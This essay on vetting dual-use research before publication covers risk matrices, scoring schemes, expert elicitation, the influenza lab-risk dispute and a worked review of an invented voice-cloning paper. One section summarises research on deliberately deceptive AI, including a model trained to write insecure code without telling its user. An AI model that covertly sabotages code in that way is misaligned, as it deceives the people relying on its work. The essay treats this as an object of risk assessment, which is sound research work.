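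His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the attacks of September 2001, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press, arguing that scraps of testimony might help terrorists. The court accepted this for all the hearings at once, without asking what any particular hearing would reveal. According to Just Security, a site that covers national security law, the government has used the mosaic theory more often since 2001 to resist requests for documents. Davis, a scholar of public information interviewed by Defense Media Network, thinks the theory is ambiguous enough to justify secrecy about almost anything officials call dangerous. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, says the problem is how people use the theory. He considers it uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but says lawyers usually offer it as an argument.

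The objection applies fully to AI papers. Anyone can claim that a paper might combine with a future result to cause a disaster, and its authors cannot prove otherwise. Language models make the claim sound more plausible without making it more specific. A manager who wants to hold a paper back for commercial reasons could easily use the claim as an excuse.

A security reviewer may, however, know about pieces that the authors have never seen. Pozen argued that courts should defer to experts on plausible claims but still check them. He pointed to *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a reporter requested summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI did not immediately disclose to their targets. The government argued that the figures would help adversaries adapt. The court examined that argument, found it too weak and ordered the release. At the time, this was the only public-records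 case in which the theory had failed.

A reviewer who wants to restrict a paper because of the mosaic effect should therefore have to produce evidence:

1. **A described harm.** The reviewer names the capability, who would use it and what damage it would do.
2. **The other pieces.** Each is a published document that the reviewer can cite, or a project that someone knows to be under way. "Someone may discover it" does not count.
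3. **A new connection.** The paper reveals something that the other pieces don't already reveal between them.
4. **A trial.** Somebody outside the project, or an AI agent, tries a harmless version of the task with the other pieces alone, then again with the paper added.
5. **An expiry date.** The restriction lapses unless a reviewer renews it.

The first three requirements come close to the conditions in Obama's order. If the reviewer can't meet them, the organisation should judge the paper without considering other results. For the most severe harms, where a trial could be dangerous, an independent expert's written explanation of how the pieces fit together could replace the fourth requirement. The second requirement should apply however severe the harm is, because without it nobody can examine the pieces the reviewer's argument relies on. When the reviewer's knowledge of a piece is confidential,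 one other person who is allowed to see the piece should confirm that it exists.

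## Combining the factors: scores, matrices or expert judgement

When a reviewer has estimated the factors in pounds and years, the harm formula turns them into a decision. Often the reviewer has only ratings, such as "likely" or "4 out of 5", and there are four common ways to combine those:

- A risk matrix is a grid that crosses a likelihood category with a severity category. Each cell has a colour, usually green, yellow or red, and the colour decides.
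- A points score turns the ratings into numbers, adds or multiplies them, and compares the total with a threshold.
- A worst-factor rule takes the single worst rating and disregards the others.
- Holistic judgement means that experts weigh everything together without a fixed rule.

### One set of ratings, four verdicts

Suppose a reviewer rates the full release of the voice-copying paper and of an invented paper on a program that redesigns proteins, scoring likelihood from 0 to 5 and danger from 1 to 5.

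| Paper | Risk | Likelihood | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice copying | Telephone fraud | 5 | 2 |
| Voice copying | Harassment of private people | 4 | 2 |
| Voice copying | Fake recordings of politicians | 3 | 3 |
| Protein design | A new toxin | 1 | 5 |

In this matrix, a cell is green (publish) if either rating is 1 or less, red (withhold) if both are at least 4, and yellow (publish with changes) otherwise. A paper's points score is the sum of each likelihood multiplied by its danger, and any paper that scores above 20 is rejected. The worst-factor rule uses the paper's highest danger rating, where 3 means publish with changes and 4 or 5 means withhold.

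| Method | Voice-copying paper | Protein paper |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Yellow: publish with changes | Green: publish |
| Points score | 27: reject | 5: publish |
| Worst factor | 3: publish with changes | 5: withhold |
| Panel of experts | Leave out the weights | Give the program to vetted laboratories only |

A different panel might reach different verdicts. The other three sets of verdicts follow from the ratings, and no two of them agree on both papers.

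The points score also depends on how finely the reviewer divides the risks. If the reviewer had treated harassment and fake recordings as a single risk of impersonation, with a likelihood of 3 and a danger of 3, the same voice-copying paper would have scored 19 and passed.

### A score from 0 to 5

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a points score for peer review. Someone first lists the specific risks that a paper's model could pose and weights each one by how dangerous its consequences may be. Each peer reviewer scores the relevant risks from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiplies each score by the risk's weight and adds up the products. If the average of the reviewers' totals is above a threshold fixed in advance, the journal can reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under much stricter requirements.

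The scheme is quick and spares low-scoring papers a longer review, but multiplying the ratings can give equal risks different scores. Suppose that each step on the likelihood and danger scales stands for ten times as much as the step below. A risk rated 5 and 1, a risk rated 3 and 3, and a risk rated 1 and 5 would then carry the same expected harm, but their products are 5, 9 and 5. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such ratings only put things in order, like finishing places in a race, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. The institute could avoid the problem by using estimated probabilities and weights proportional to the harm, but reviewers would then have to do the full calculation that the score was meant to spare them.

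Averaging can also hide a risk that only a specialist recognises. Suppose a risk has a weight of 5, two reviewers know little about it and score it 0, and a specialist scores it 5. Their totals are 0, 0 and 25, so the average of 8.3 falls below the threshold of 20 and the paper passes. A journal could reduce this danger by examining any paper whose totals differ widely. The institute concedes that its procedure could wrongly rate a model as low risk, but considers it unrealistic to hold every paper to the stricter standard. The score also leaves out the benefit to defenders and how soon others would find the result.

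### The worst score decides

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use a worst-factor rule for research on AI systems that deceive people. They took the idea from biosafety levels, which set a laboratory's precautions by what a microbe can do, whatever the scientist intends. An evaluator scores the research from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

- how many of five ethical principles its misuse could violate;
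- how severe the harm could be;
- whether anyone could reverse it;
- how many people it could affect;
- whether it would fall on people less able to protect themselves.

The highest score sets the level. Level 1 requires little beyond ordinary research ethics. At level 3 and above, researchers who build a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect and mitigate it. At level 4 they must notify regulators, pay for outside security audits and remove critical details before publication.

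Two of the eight published papers that Starace and colleagues classified show how the worst-factor rule differs from adding up the scores. One describes a system that learned to play Werewolf, a party game of bluffing, and it scores 2 on all five dimensions. The other describes a model that researchers trained to write insecure code without telling the user, and it scores 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. Both add up to 10, so a simple points score would treat them alike. The worst-factor rule uses only the highest score, so it puts the game-playing system at level 2 and the insecure-code model at level 3.

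But the result then depends heavily on single ratings. If the evaluator had scored the insecure-code paper 2 for ethical principles, the paper would have dropped to level 2 and its authors would not have had to develop a detector. Errors also push the level up more often than down. Suppose an evaluator has an independent 10 per cent chance of scoring each dimension one step too high, and never scores too low. A paper whose five true scores are all 2 would reach level 3 about 41 per cent of the time.

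Starace and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of the severity score so that a catastrophic but improbable harm still counts. However, two of their evaluators separately realised that they had been using an unwritten criterion in borderline cases, which one called transferability and the other called the probability of real-world harm. When scores fall near a boundary, the published framework now advises evaluators to consider whether the method would work outside an artificial setting, so likelihood still affects those cases.

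For papers in general, a worst-factor rule works better as a trigger for closer review than as a final decision, because almost every paper in biology or computer security has some possible misuse that somebody could rate 5 for danger.

### Why a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order

The best-known criticism of matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. They can also rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

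Krisper repeats one of his examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but the ounce counts as negligible damage and the ten pounds as marginal or critical. The matrix therefore rates the frequent leak medium and the weekly one high, even though the frequent leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much.

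A better choice of colours cannot remove the problem entirely, as *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains. The proof puts severity on the horizontal axis and likelihood on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, and defines risk as their product. Cox's minimum requirement is that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. If a red cell shares a border with a green one, the line of equal risk through the middle of that border cuts through both cells, because the line slopes downwards while the border is horizontal or vertical. Part of the green cell then lies above the line and part of the red cell lies below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones, which breaks the requirement. Red can therefore never touch green along an edge, and a matrix needs at least three colours.

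Cox adds two more requirements. A risk that grows in both likelihood and severity should pass through yellow on its way from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all three requirements. It makes the left column and bottom row green, the top right cell red and the other three cells yellow.

Even this grid ranks some larger risks below smaller ones. A risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.30 has a product of 0.285 but falls in a green cell, while a risk of 0.35 on both scales has a product of only 0.12 and falls in a yellow one.

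Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and minor harms are common. For example, a two-by-two grid might divide each scale at 0.5, with green at the bottom left, red at the top right and yellow in the other two cells. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, a risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is yellow, and likelihood times severity is 0.09. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is green, but the product is 0.14. Every yellow risk in this example is smaller than every green one, so ranking the risks at random would be more accurate. The hazards of AI papers may well follow this pattern, since fraud is common and engineered epidemics are rare.

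It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu built a matrix for infections from blood transfusions, where the more severe harms are also rarer, and compared it with estimates from the actual record. They confirmed the problem but found its practical extent limited in their data, and advised against abandoning matrices altogether. Users also introduce errors. According to a summary published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a review of papers that used matrices found that most had coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

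Julian Talbot (2018), who writes for risk managers, accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. He still values them because they prompt discussion, give some consistency and keep attention on the largest risks. A reviewer can get those benefits from a grid coloured as Cox requires, used only for a first sorting. Any risk in a red cell of that grid is larger than any risk in a green cell, so the grid can separate the extremes. Risks in yellow cells need an actual estimate.

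### Trained raters and the same software flaw

Every method so far assumes that two people would rate the same paper similarly. The best evidence on this comes from CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws. Its scorers have a detailed manual, fixed definitions and a program they can test.

People who use the same scoring system still disagree. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Julia Wunder, Andreas Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and found that they rated parts of the score inconsistently even for very common types of security flaw. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings from before. In 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who proposed changes to CVSS cited an earlier study in which more than half of respondents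 did not consistently score within a range of four points, which can be the difference between a medium flaw and a critical one.

Small differences in interpretation can change a category. For example, a flaw scored 9.8 (critical) drops to 8.8 (high) if the scorer decides that the victim first has to click on something. Krisper describes a similar weakness in the safety standard for cars, which lets engineers rate exposure to a hazard either by how often it occurs or by how long it lasts. Switching between them can change the rating, and lowering the result by one class can halve the work of developing the part.

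Most users in the 2024 study knew about these problems and still considered CVSS useful. Hazard ratings for papers are probably less consistent than CVSS scores, because raters have to imagine future readers as well as understand the method. Reviewers should therefore treat two ratings that differ by one step as the same unless they can give a reason for the difference.

### Two estimates of the same accident

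Krisper proposes replacing ratings with estimates of real quantities, using ranges to express the uncertainty. Careful people can differ widely in these estimates, as they did in a dispute over influenza experiments.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous in mammals. That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how likely a laboratory accident was to start a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories handling dangerous agents had reported 4 worker infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. The laboratories of one US research institute had recorded 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker-year. The chance that one infected worker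 would set off global spread, estimated from models, was 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying each infection rate by this chance gave a pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, or 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per full-time worker-year.

They then multiplied the world's 7 billion people by the share a pandemic infects, 24 to 38 per cent, and by a death rate of 1 to 60 per cent among those infected. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but these inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip, because their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year fits a figure near 20 million.

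Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the disputed H5N1 studies, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He put the chance of an infection that spreads beyond his own laboratory at between 0.25 and 3 in a trillion per person-year. For the ten people with access to the facility, that meant less than one such infection in 33 billion years. His estimate is about 2 billion times lower than the other side's per worker-year, and about 40 million times lower per laboratory-year.

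The table breaks down the gap of 2 billion.

| Input that Fouchier changed | Makes the risk lower by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate of 1 in 70,000 person-years instead of 1 in 100 | 700 | US reports, which listed no infections with viruses |
| Airtight cabinets, training, staff working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy of flu vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy in studies |
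| Less virus given off by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100 | Assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact or none instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

The largest single difference comes from the starting rate, which Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, which is close to their own figure. The 70,000 person-years also included everyone with permission to enter, however little time they spent inside.

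They called the factors of 10 for safety features and 100 for quarantine arbitrary, and thought drugs and vaccine together would cut the amount of virus a worker sheds by a factor of 5 to 8 at best. They also said Fouchier had counted some protections twice, since many workers in the accident records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

Their most useful objection for a reviewer of papers is that the protections can fail together. Several of Fouchier's factors work only if somebody notices the infection, or if the accident happens in his laboratory. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent material out of secure laboratories, wrongly believing it was harmless or free of the dangerous strain. Suppose two protections each cut the chance of spread a hundredfold, but neither works in the one infection in ten that nobody notices. Multiplying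 the factors suggests a 10,000-fold reduction. The actual reduction is only about tenfold, because the average remaining risk is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1, of the original. A reviewer can easily make the same mistake with a paper by multiplying the effects of a detector, a bank's call-back check and a warning to customers, when all three fail if the fraudster has taken over the customer's telephone number.

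Very small risk estimates also deserve suspicion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be far larger. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that Fouchier's reasoning failed and his critics' lowest figure was right, that alone would add 5 in 10 billion to the yearly risk per person, more than a hundred times his highest estimate.

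Fouchier also made fair points. Laboratories differ, general accident records leave out the special precautions in his, and nobody had recorded an infection during a decade of such transmission studies. He also argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this reduces the benefit along with the risk. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three quarters, but health officials who used the mutations to identify dangerous viruses would be wrong at least three times out of four. A reviewer who uses an assumption to lower a paper's estimated harm should also apply it to the estimated benefit.

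That April, Fouchier (2015) was still defending his figures against another critic, Lynn Klotz, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. The US government commissioned a long assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its 2016 report mainly compared experiments with one another, because the data on accidents were too limited for reliable estimates of absolute risk.

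Comparison helps with papers as well. Releasing the voice-copying paper in full adds £5.0 million of theft a year, and releasing it without the weights adds £3.2 million. If the reviewer's estimate of what each fraudster steals is twice the true amount, both figures halve, but the full release is still about 1.6 times as bad. An error in an input that both versions share therefore doesn't change their ranking. It can change whether either version does more harm than good, because the benefit to banks doesn't halve with the theft.

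Both sides also had a stake. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly supported the moratorium, and they wanted people without a personal stake to direct the assessment. A small research group may be unable to arrange this, but someone other than the authors can at least choose the inputs.

### What experts do better than rules

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with fixed rules for decades, mostly in medicine and mental health. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in which a clinician and a formula predicted the same outcomes. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the clinicians clearly did better in only eight studies. Unlike a formula, people tend to weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next.

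The finding is hard to apply to papers. The formulas in those studies mostly took their weights from records of earlier patients' outcomes. Nobody has a record of which AI papers led to harm, so the weights in a points score for papers are somebody's judgement. Writing them down makes that judgement consistent and open to criticism, but not necessarily correct.

Experts are better at spotting a fact that the rule leaves out. Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, which should be ignored by anyone who knows he has just broken his leg. In the protein example above, an expert might know that the companies that make DNA have not yet updated their screening software, which would matter more than any of the ratings. An expert can also see that two ratings depend on the same fact, or that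 one version of a release would avoid most of the harm. The danger is that experts see such exceptions too often. A panel that overrides a score should write down the fact that justified it, so that others can check whether it was true.

Panels also split, and it is hard to tell why from the vote alone. When the US biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper, its members mostly disagreed about facts, so more evidence might have narrowed the split. Evidence will not settle a disagreement over how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit. A reviewer who asks each member to score each factor can tell which kind of disagreement the panel has.

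### Independent estimates, discussion, revised estimates

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for getting such numbers. A widely used version is the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The organiser first words each question so that it has only one possible meaning. For example, the organiser would ask "How many of 100 lone fraudsters could copy a voice within a month of reading this paper?" instead of "Is the method dangerous?"

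Each expert answers alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then how sure they are that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from settling on a number and then placing a narrow range around it. The organiser shows everyone the answers without names. The group discusses why the answers differ but doesn't have to agree. Then each expert privately revises their answer, and the organiser averages the results.

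Suppose five experts privately estimate how many of 100 fraudsters would succeed, and their answers are 10, 15, 15, 20 and 80. The average is 28, which none of them believes. In the discussion, the fifth expert explains that a free program already does the hardest step for anyone who has the paper's settings. The others try the program and revise their estimates to 50, 60, 60 and 55, while the fifth comes down to 75, so the new average is 60. If the fifth expert had instead misread the paper, the estimates would have settled near 15. In either case, the discussion produces a better figure than averaging the first estimates. Making those estimates privately also prevents a senior colleague from swaying the others by speaking first.

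Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2018 study of the Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, who estimated 14 quantities that were not yet known. The group averages proved almost always more accurate than individual members' estimates, and discussion improved both. An earlier study by Mark Burgman and colleagues found that experts largely agree on which of their peers are most expert, but that this reputation poorly predicts who answers most accurately. A panel should therefore include several kinds of knowledge and give its most eminent member no extra weight.

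Elicitation can't remove an error that everyone shares. Experts and forecasters predicted results that were too high for both groups in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and averaging in more people with the same belief would not have helped. Elicitation also works best when the experts later learn the right answers, which rarely happens with misuse. Reviewers can get some feedback by predicting things they can check later, such as whether another group will publish the result within a year or whether a named bank will be running the detector by March. After twenty or thirty such predictions, an organisation will know whether its reviewers' ranges are too narrow.

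The panel can enter the revised estimates into the harm formula as ranges. If the verdict is the same at both ends of each range, the panel has little left to decide. If the verdict changes across a range, the panel can look for more evidence on that estimate before it votes.

### Do reviewers agree about papers?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether reviewers who read the same AI paper agree on how hazardous it is. No such test seems to exist for reviewers of dual-use biology research either, although some of them have applied written criteria for more than a decade.

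The closest evidence on how often reviewers of AI papers agree concerns scientific quality. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two separate committees review the same 882 submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23 per cent of the papers. Judging hazard might be easier, because most papers are plainly harmless, or harder, because few reviewers have any training in it.

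An organisation can test how well its own reviewers agree, but it shouldn't use the simple rate of agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 papers out of 200 and agree about 180 of the 200. That is 90 per cent agreement, but two people who each flagged a tenth of the papers at random would agree 82 per cent of the time on average, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the reviewers achieved. In this example it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which most guides would call moderate. The reviewers flagged only 10 papers in common, so half of the papers flagged by one were not flagged by the other.

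With agreement this low, whether a borderline paper reaches the panel depends on who reads it. The organisation could send a paper to the panel whenever either reviewer flags it. The panel would then see 30 papers instead of 20, including the 10 that only the second reviewer flagged.

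## A worked review of one invented paper

An invented paper describes a method that clones a person's voice from a few seconds of audio on an ordinary laptop. The researchers have written the text and the code, trained the weights, and built a detector that recognises voices the method has produced. This is not the voice-copying paper from the earlier examples. Every figure about it is an assumption for the United States, in dollars.

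The reviewer's threat model has two misusers. One phones parents in their child's voice and begs for money, and the other phones a company's finance staff in the chief executive's voice and orders a transfer. The reviewer assumes that voice fraud already costs $100 million a year, and that another group would publish the same method in eight months on average. The authors could do one of three things:

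1. Release everything, including the code, the weights and the detector. Fraudsters would steal an additional $30 million a year, and the detector would prevent $10 million.
2. Publish the paper without code or weights. Skilled programmers could still rebuild the method, adding $12 million a year, and other researchers could still build detectors from the description, preventing $8 million.
3. Publish nothing and give the detector privately to banks. This would add no theft and prevent $6 million a year, because only those banks would have it.

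### Checking the assumptions against fraud figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $893 million in 2025 losses from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mentioned AI, but $632 million of that went to investment scams. Two smaller categories fit the threat model. Victims lost over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, and businesses lost over $30 million to AI-assisted scams that trick staff into sending payments. Some of the business scams used only written messages, so the reported losses from the two kinds of voice fraud are roughly $5 million to $35 million.

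Most victims never report to the federal government. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a survey of 5,173 adults, estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams of all kinds in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission received consumer reports of $16 billion in losses. Multiplying the voice-fraud figures by the same ratio, 4.25, gives $21 million to $149 million. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, which puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and applying the same multiple to voice fraud would give $35 million to $245 million.

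The assumed $100 million lies within both ranges, but neither ratio comes from voice fraud. Gallup asked individuals, and companies may be more likely to report a large theft. But the FBI thinks many victims don't realise AI was involved. A range of $20 million to $250 million would be fair.

The additional $30 million is harder to defend. *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise* (Duffy, 2026) reports that existing tools can make a convincing copy of a voice from a few seconds of audio, and that some let a caller speak in another person's voice in real time. The paper would add a free program that runs on the fraudster's own machine, where no company can charge him, check who he is or keep records.

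Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, use voice cloning to explain how research leads to harm. Misusers have to know about a capability, be able to use it, and find it profitable enough to continue. Fraudsters already know about voice cloning and profit from it, so the uplift depends on how much easier the paper under review makes their work. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that a new voice tool could fit into existing telephone scams, and that callers can easily fake the number the victim sees. A 30 per cent rise in voice fraud is therefore possible. But if free programs already do the same on a laptop, the rise could be only 3 per cent, so a colleague should try them before anyone relies on the $30 million estimate.

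The $6 million estimate also needs checking, because a bank can only test the calls it receives. Duffy describes a California mother who sent thousands of dollars to fraudsters after a call in which she heard what sounded like her daughter in distress. That call didn't go to her bank, so a detector there couldn't have caught it. The estimate makes sense only if enough fraudsters phone banks while posing as customers, so the authors should ask the banks how often that happens.

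### The three options in numbers

By the harm formula, full release has a net cost of (30 − 10) × 8/12, or $13.3 million. A negative net cost means that the option reduces fraud.

| Option | Added theft per year | Prevented theft per year | Net cost, 8-month wait | Net cost, 2-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $30 million | $10 million | $13.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Paper without code or weights | $12 million | $8 million | $2.7 million | $0.7 million |
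| Detector given privately to banks | None | $6 million | −$4.0 million | −$1.0 million |

Leaving out the code and weights prevents $18 million a year of added theft and loses only $2 million of protection, so it cuts the net cost by four fifths. Giving the detector to banks is the only option that reduces fraud.

Harm and benefit both scale with the time until another group publishes, so changing that time changes the size of every net figure but not its sign. If the wait were two months instead of eight, each figure would be a quarter as large. Suppose the reviewer follows Shevlane and Dafoe in ignoring other research groups, and misusers would need three years to find the method themselves. Full release would then cost $60 million, and the private detector would save $18 million.

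A small chance of a very large loss affects the total far more than the wait does. If full release adds a 1 per cent chance of a $5 billion loss before anyone else publishes, it adds $50 million to the expected cost. That is almost four times the $13.3 million from ordinary fraud and brings the total to $63.3 million.

The reviewer should ask how voice cloning could cause a loss that large. All the business email scams reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, cost $3.05 billion. At the average reported loss for internet crime, $20,699, a $5 billion loss would take about 242,000 victims, almost eleven times the number of AI-related complaints that year. An automated campaign might reach that many people before banks and telephone companies reacted, but a 1 per cent chance looks high. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the rare loss would add only $0.5 million. The two costs are equal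 at about 1 in 375. The reviewer doesn't have to settle the probability, because full release is already the worst option without counting the rare loss.

### When release would become a net gain

Leaving aside the rare loss, full release reduces fraud only if the detector prevents more theft than the release adds. Either the detector must prevent more than $30 million a year, three times the assumed figure, or the added theft must fall below $10 million. If the 1 per cent chance is right, the detector would have to prevent more than $105 million a year to make up for it within eight months, which is more than all the voice fraud assumed to exist today.

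Release also has to do better than the private detector, which is a stricter test. Suppose the paper without code or weights always adds two fifths as much theft as full release, as it does here, and the prevented theft stays the same. Leaving the rare loss aside, the private detector is the best option if full release would add at least $5 million a year in theft. Below that, publishing the paper without code or weights is better, and below about $3.3 million full release is best. The reviewer's choice would therefore change only if the $30 million estimate were six times too high. An error that large is possible because existing tools can already do so much, so testing those tools is the most useful check the group can make.

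### The same paper on a checklist and in a matrix

Like the earlier voice-copying paper, this one matches Partnership on AI's risk factors for impersonation and scale. Three more matches are arguable:

- It may affect vulnerable people. According to the FBI, people over 60 made 14 per cent of AI-related complaints in 2025 but lost 39 per cent of the money.
- It may be a significant advance in a contentious domain, although existing tools make "significant" doubtful.
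- It may weaken institutions that rely on a familiar voice.

The paper does not differ radically from common designs. Its matches on the list justify a closer review. But the list covers the research, not the form of release, so all three release options get the same ticks. The paper would also get nearly the same ticks if free programs could already do everything it describes, and a reviewer who stopped at the list would learn nothing about the detector.

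The reviewer can use the three-by-three matrix that meets Cox's requirements, where a low rating on either scale makes a risk green. In this example, a likelihood below 5 per cent is low and one above 50 per cent is high. A loss below $5 million is low in severity, and one above $1 billion is high.

| Risk over eight months | Likelihood | Severity | Colour | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud after full release | High | Medium | Yellow | $20 million |
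| Ordinary fraud after publishing without code or weights | High | Medium | Yellow | $8 million |
| A single $5 billion loss after full release | Low | High | Green | $50 million |

The matrix gives the largest average loss the safest colour, and it gives the two kinds of release the same colour although one adds two and a half times as much theft as the other. It also leaves out the theft that the detector prevents, so it can't show that the private detector does more good than withholding everything.

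### What the sum leaves out

Some people lose their voice to motor neurone disease or throat surgery. A speech device that uses a clone of their old voice lets them sound like themselves again, and a method that needs only seconds of audio would help those who never made long recordings. The paper alone would do little for them because they need a working program. Full release costs $17.3 million more than the private detector. If 1,000 people would use the program during the eight months, it would have to be worth more than $17,300 to each of them to justify that cost. Some would probably say it is. But the authors could provide most of this benefit at a much lower risk by giving the program to speech clinics that agree not to pass it on. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention translation and audio editing as other legitimate uses, and those users could more easily wait eight months.

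The sum also includes only stolen money. Nearly three quarters of the people who told Gallup about a scam in their household said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida* describes how criminals copied an immigration lawyer's voice and identity to target immigrants seeking legal help. These victims might lose a chance to get legal advice as well as the fee.

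Cloning can do harm even when nobody uses it, because people can dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Ovadya and Whittlestone cite claims that videos were faked, which helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. People can already make such claims because convincing tools exist, so the paper would add little to this harm.

One omitted consideration favours publication. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that some public concern may be necessary before telephone companies make it harder to fake a caller's number. Giving a detector quietly to banks would not raise that concern, although the authors could also brief the telephone companies.

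### The record

The reviewer should leave a record short enough for a successor to read in a few minutes. For this paper it might look like this:

| Entry | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Paper | Voice cloning from seconds of audio on a laptop. Reviewed 1 December 2026. |
| Misusers | Callers who pose as relatives; gangs that pose as company executives. |
| Assumptions | Voice fraud costs $100 million a year (range $20 million to $250 million). Full release adds $30 million and prevents $10 million. The paper without code or weights adds $12 million and prevents $8 million. A private detector adds nothing and prevents $6 million. Others publish in eight months on average. |
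| Confidence | Low in the $30 million and in the chance of a $5 billion loss. Moderate in the choice, because it holds unless full release would add less than $5 million a year. |
| Decision | Give the detector to banks now. Hold back the paper, code and weights. Offer the program to speech clinics under a written agreement. |
| Outside the sum | Benefit to people who have lost their voice; distress to victims; risk of a leak from a clinic or bank. |
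| What would change the decision | A colleague gets equally good results from free programs on a laptop. |
| Look again | 1 June 2027, or sooner if another group publishes a comparable method. |

The ranges and the confidence entry matter most to later readers of the record because they show which estimates the reviewer doubted. If the record contained only the decision, a later reviewer could not tell whether new evidence should change it.

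If the average wait before someone else publishes is eight months, there is a 55 per cent chance that someone will have done so by the June date. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that the boards overseeing research on human subjects can re-examine a study after approving it and suspend it if necessary. A later review of a research paper is useful only for the parts that the authors have held back.

If another group has released comparable code by June, holding back the paper no longer prevents much theft, and the authors can publish it for its scientific value. If nobody has, the reviewer should lengthen the estimated wait, which strengthens the case for holding the paper back.
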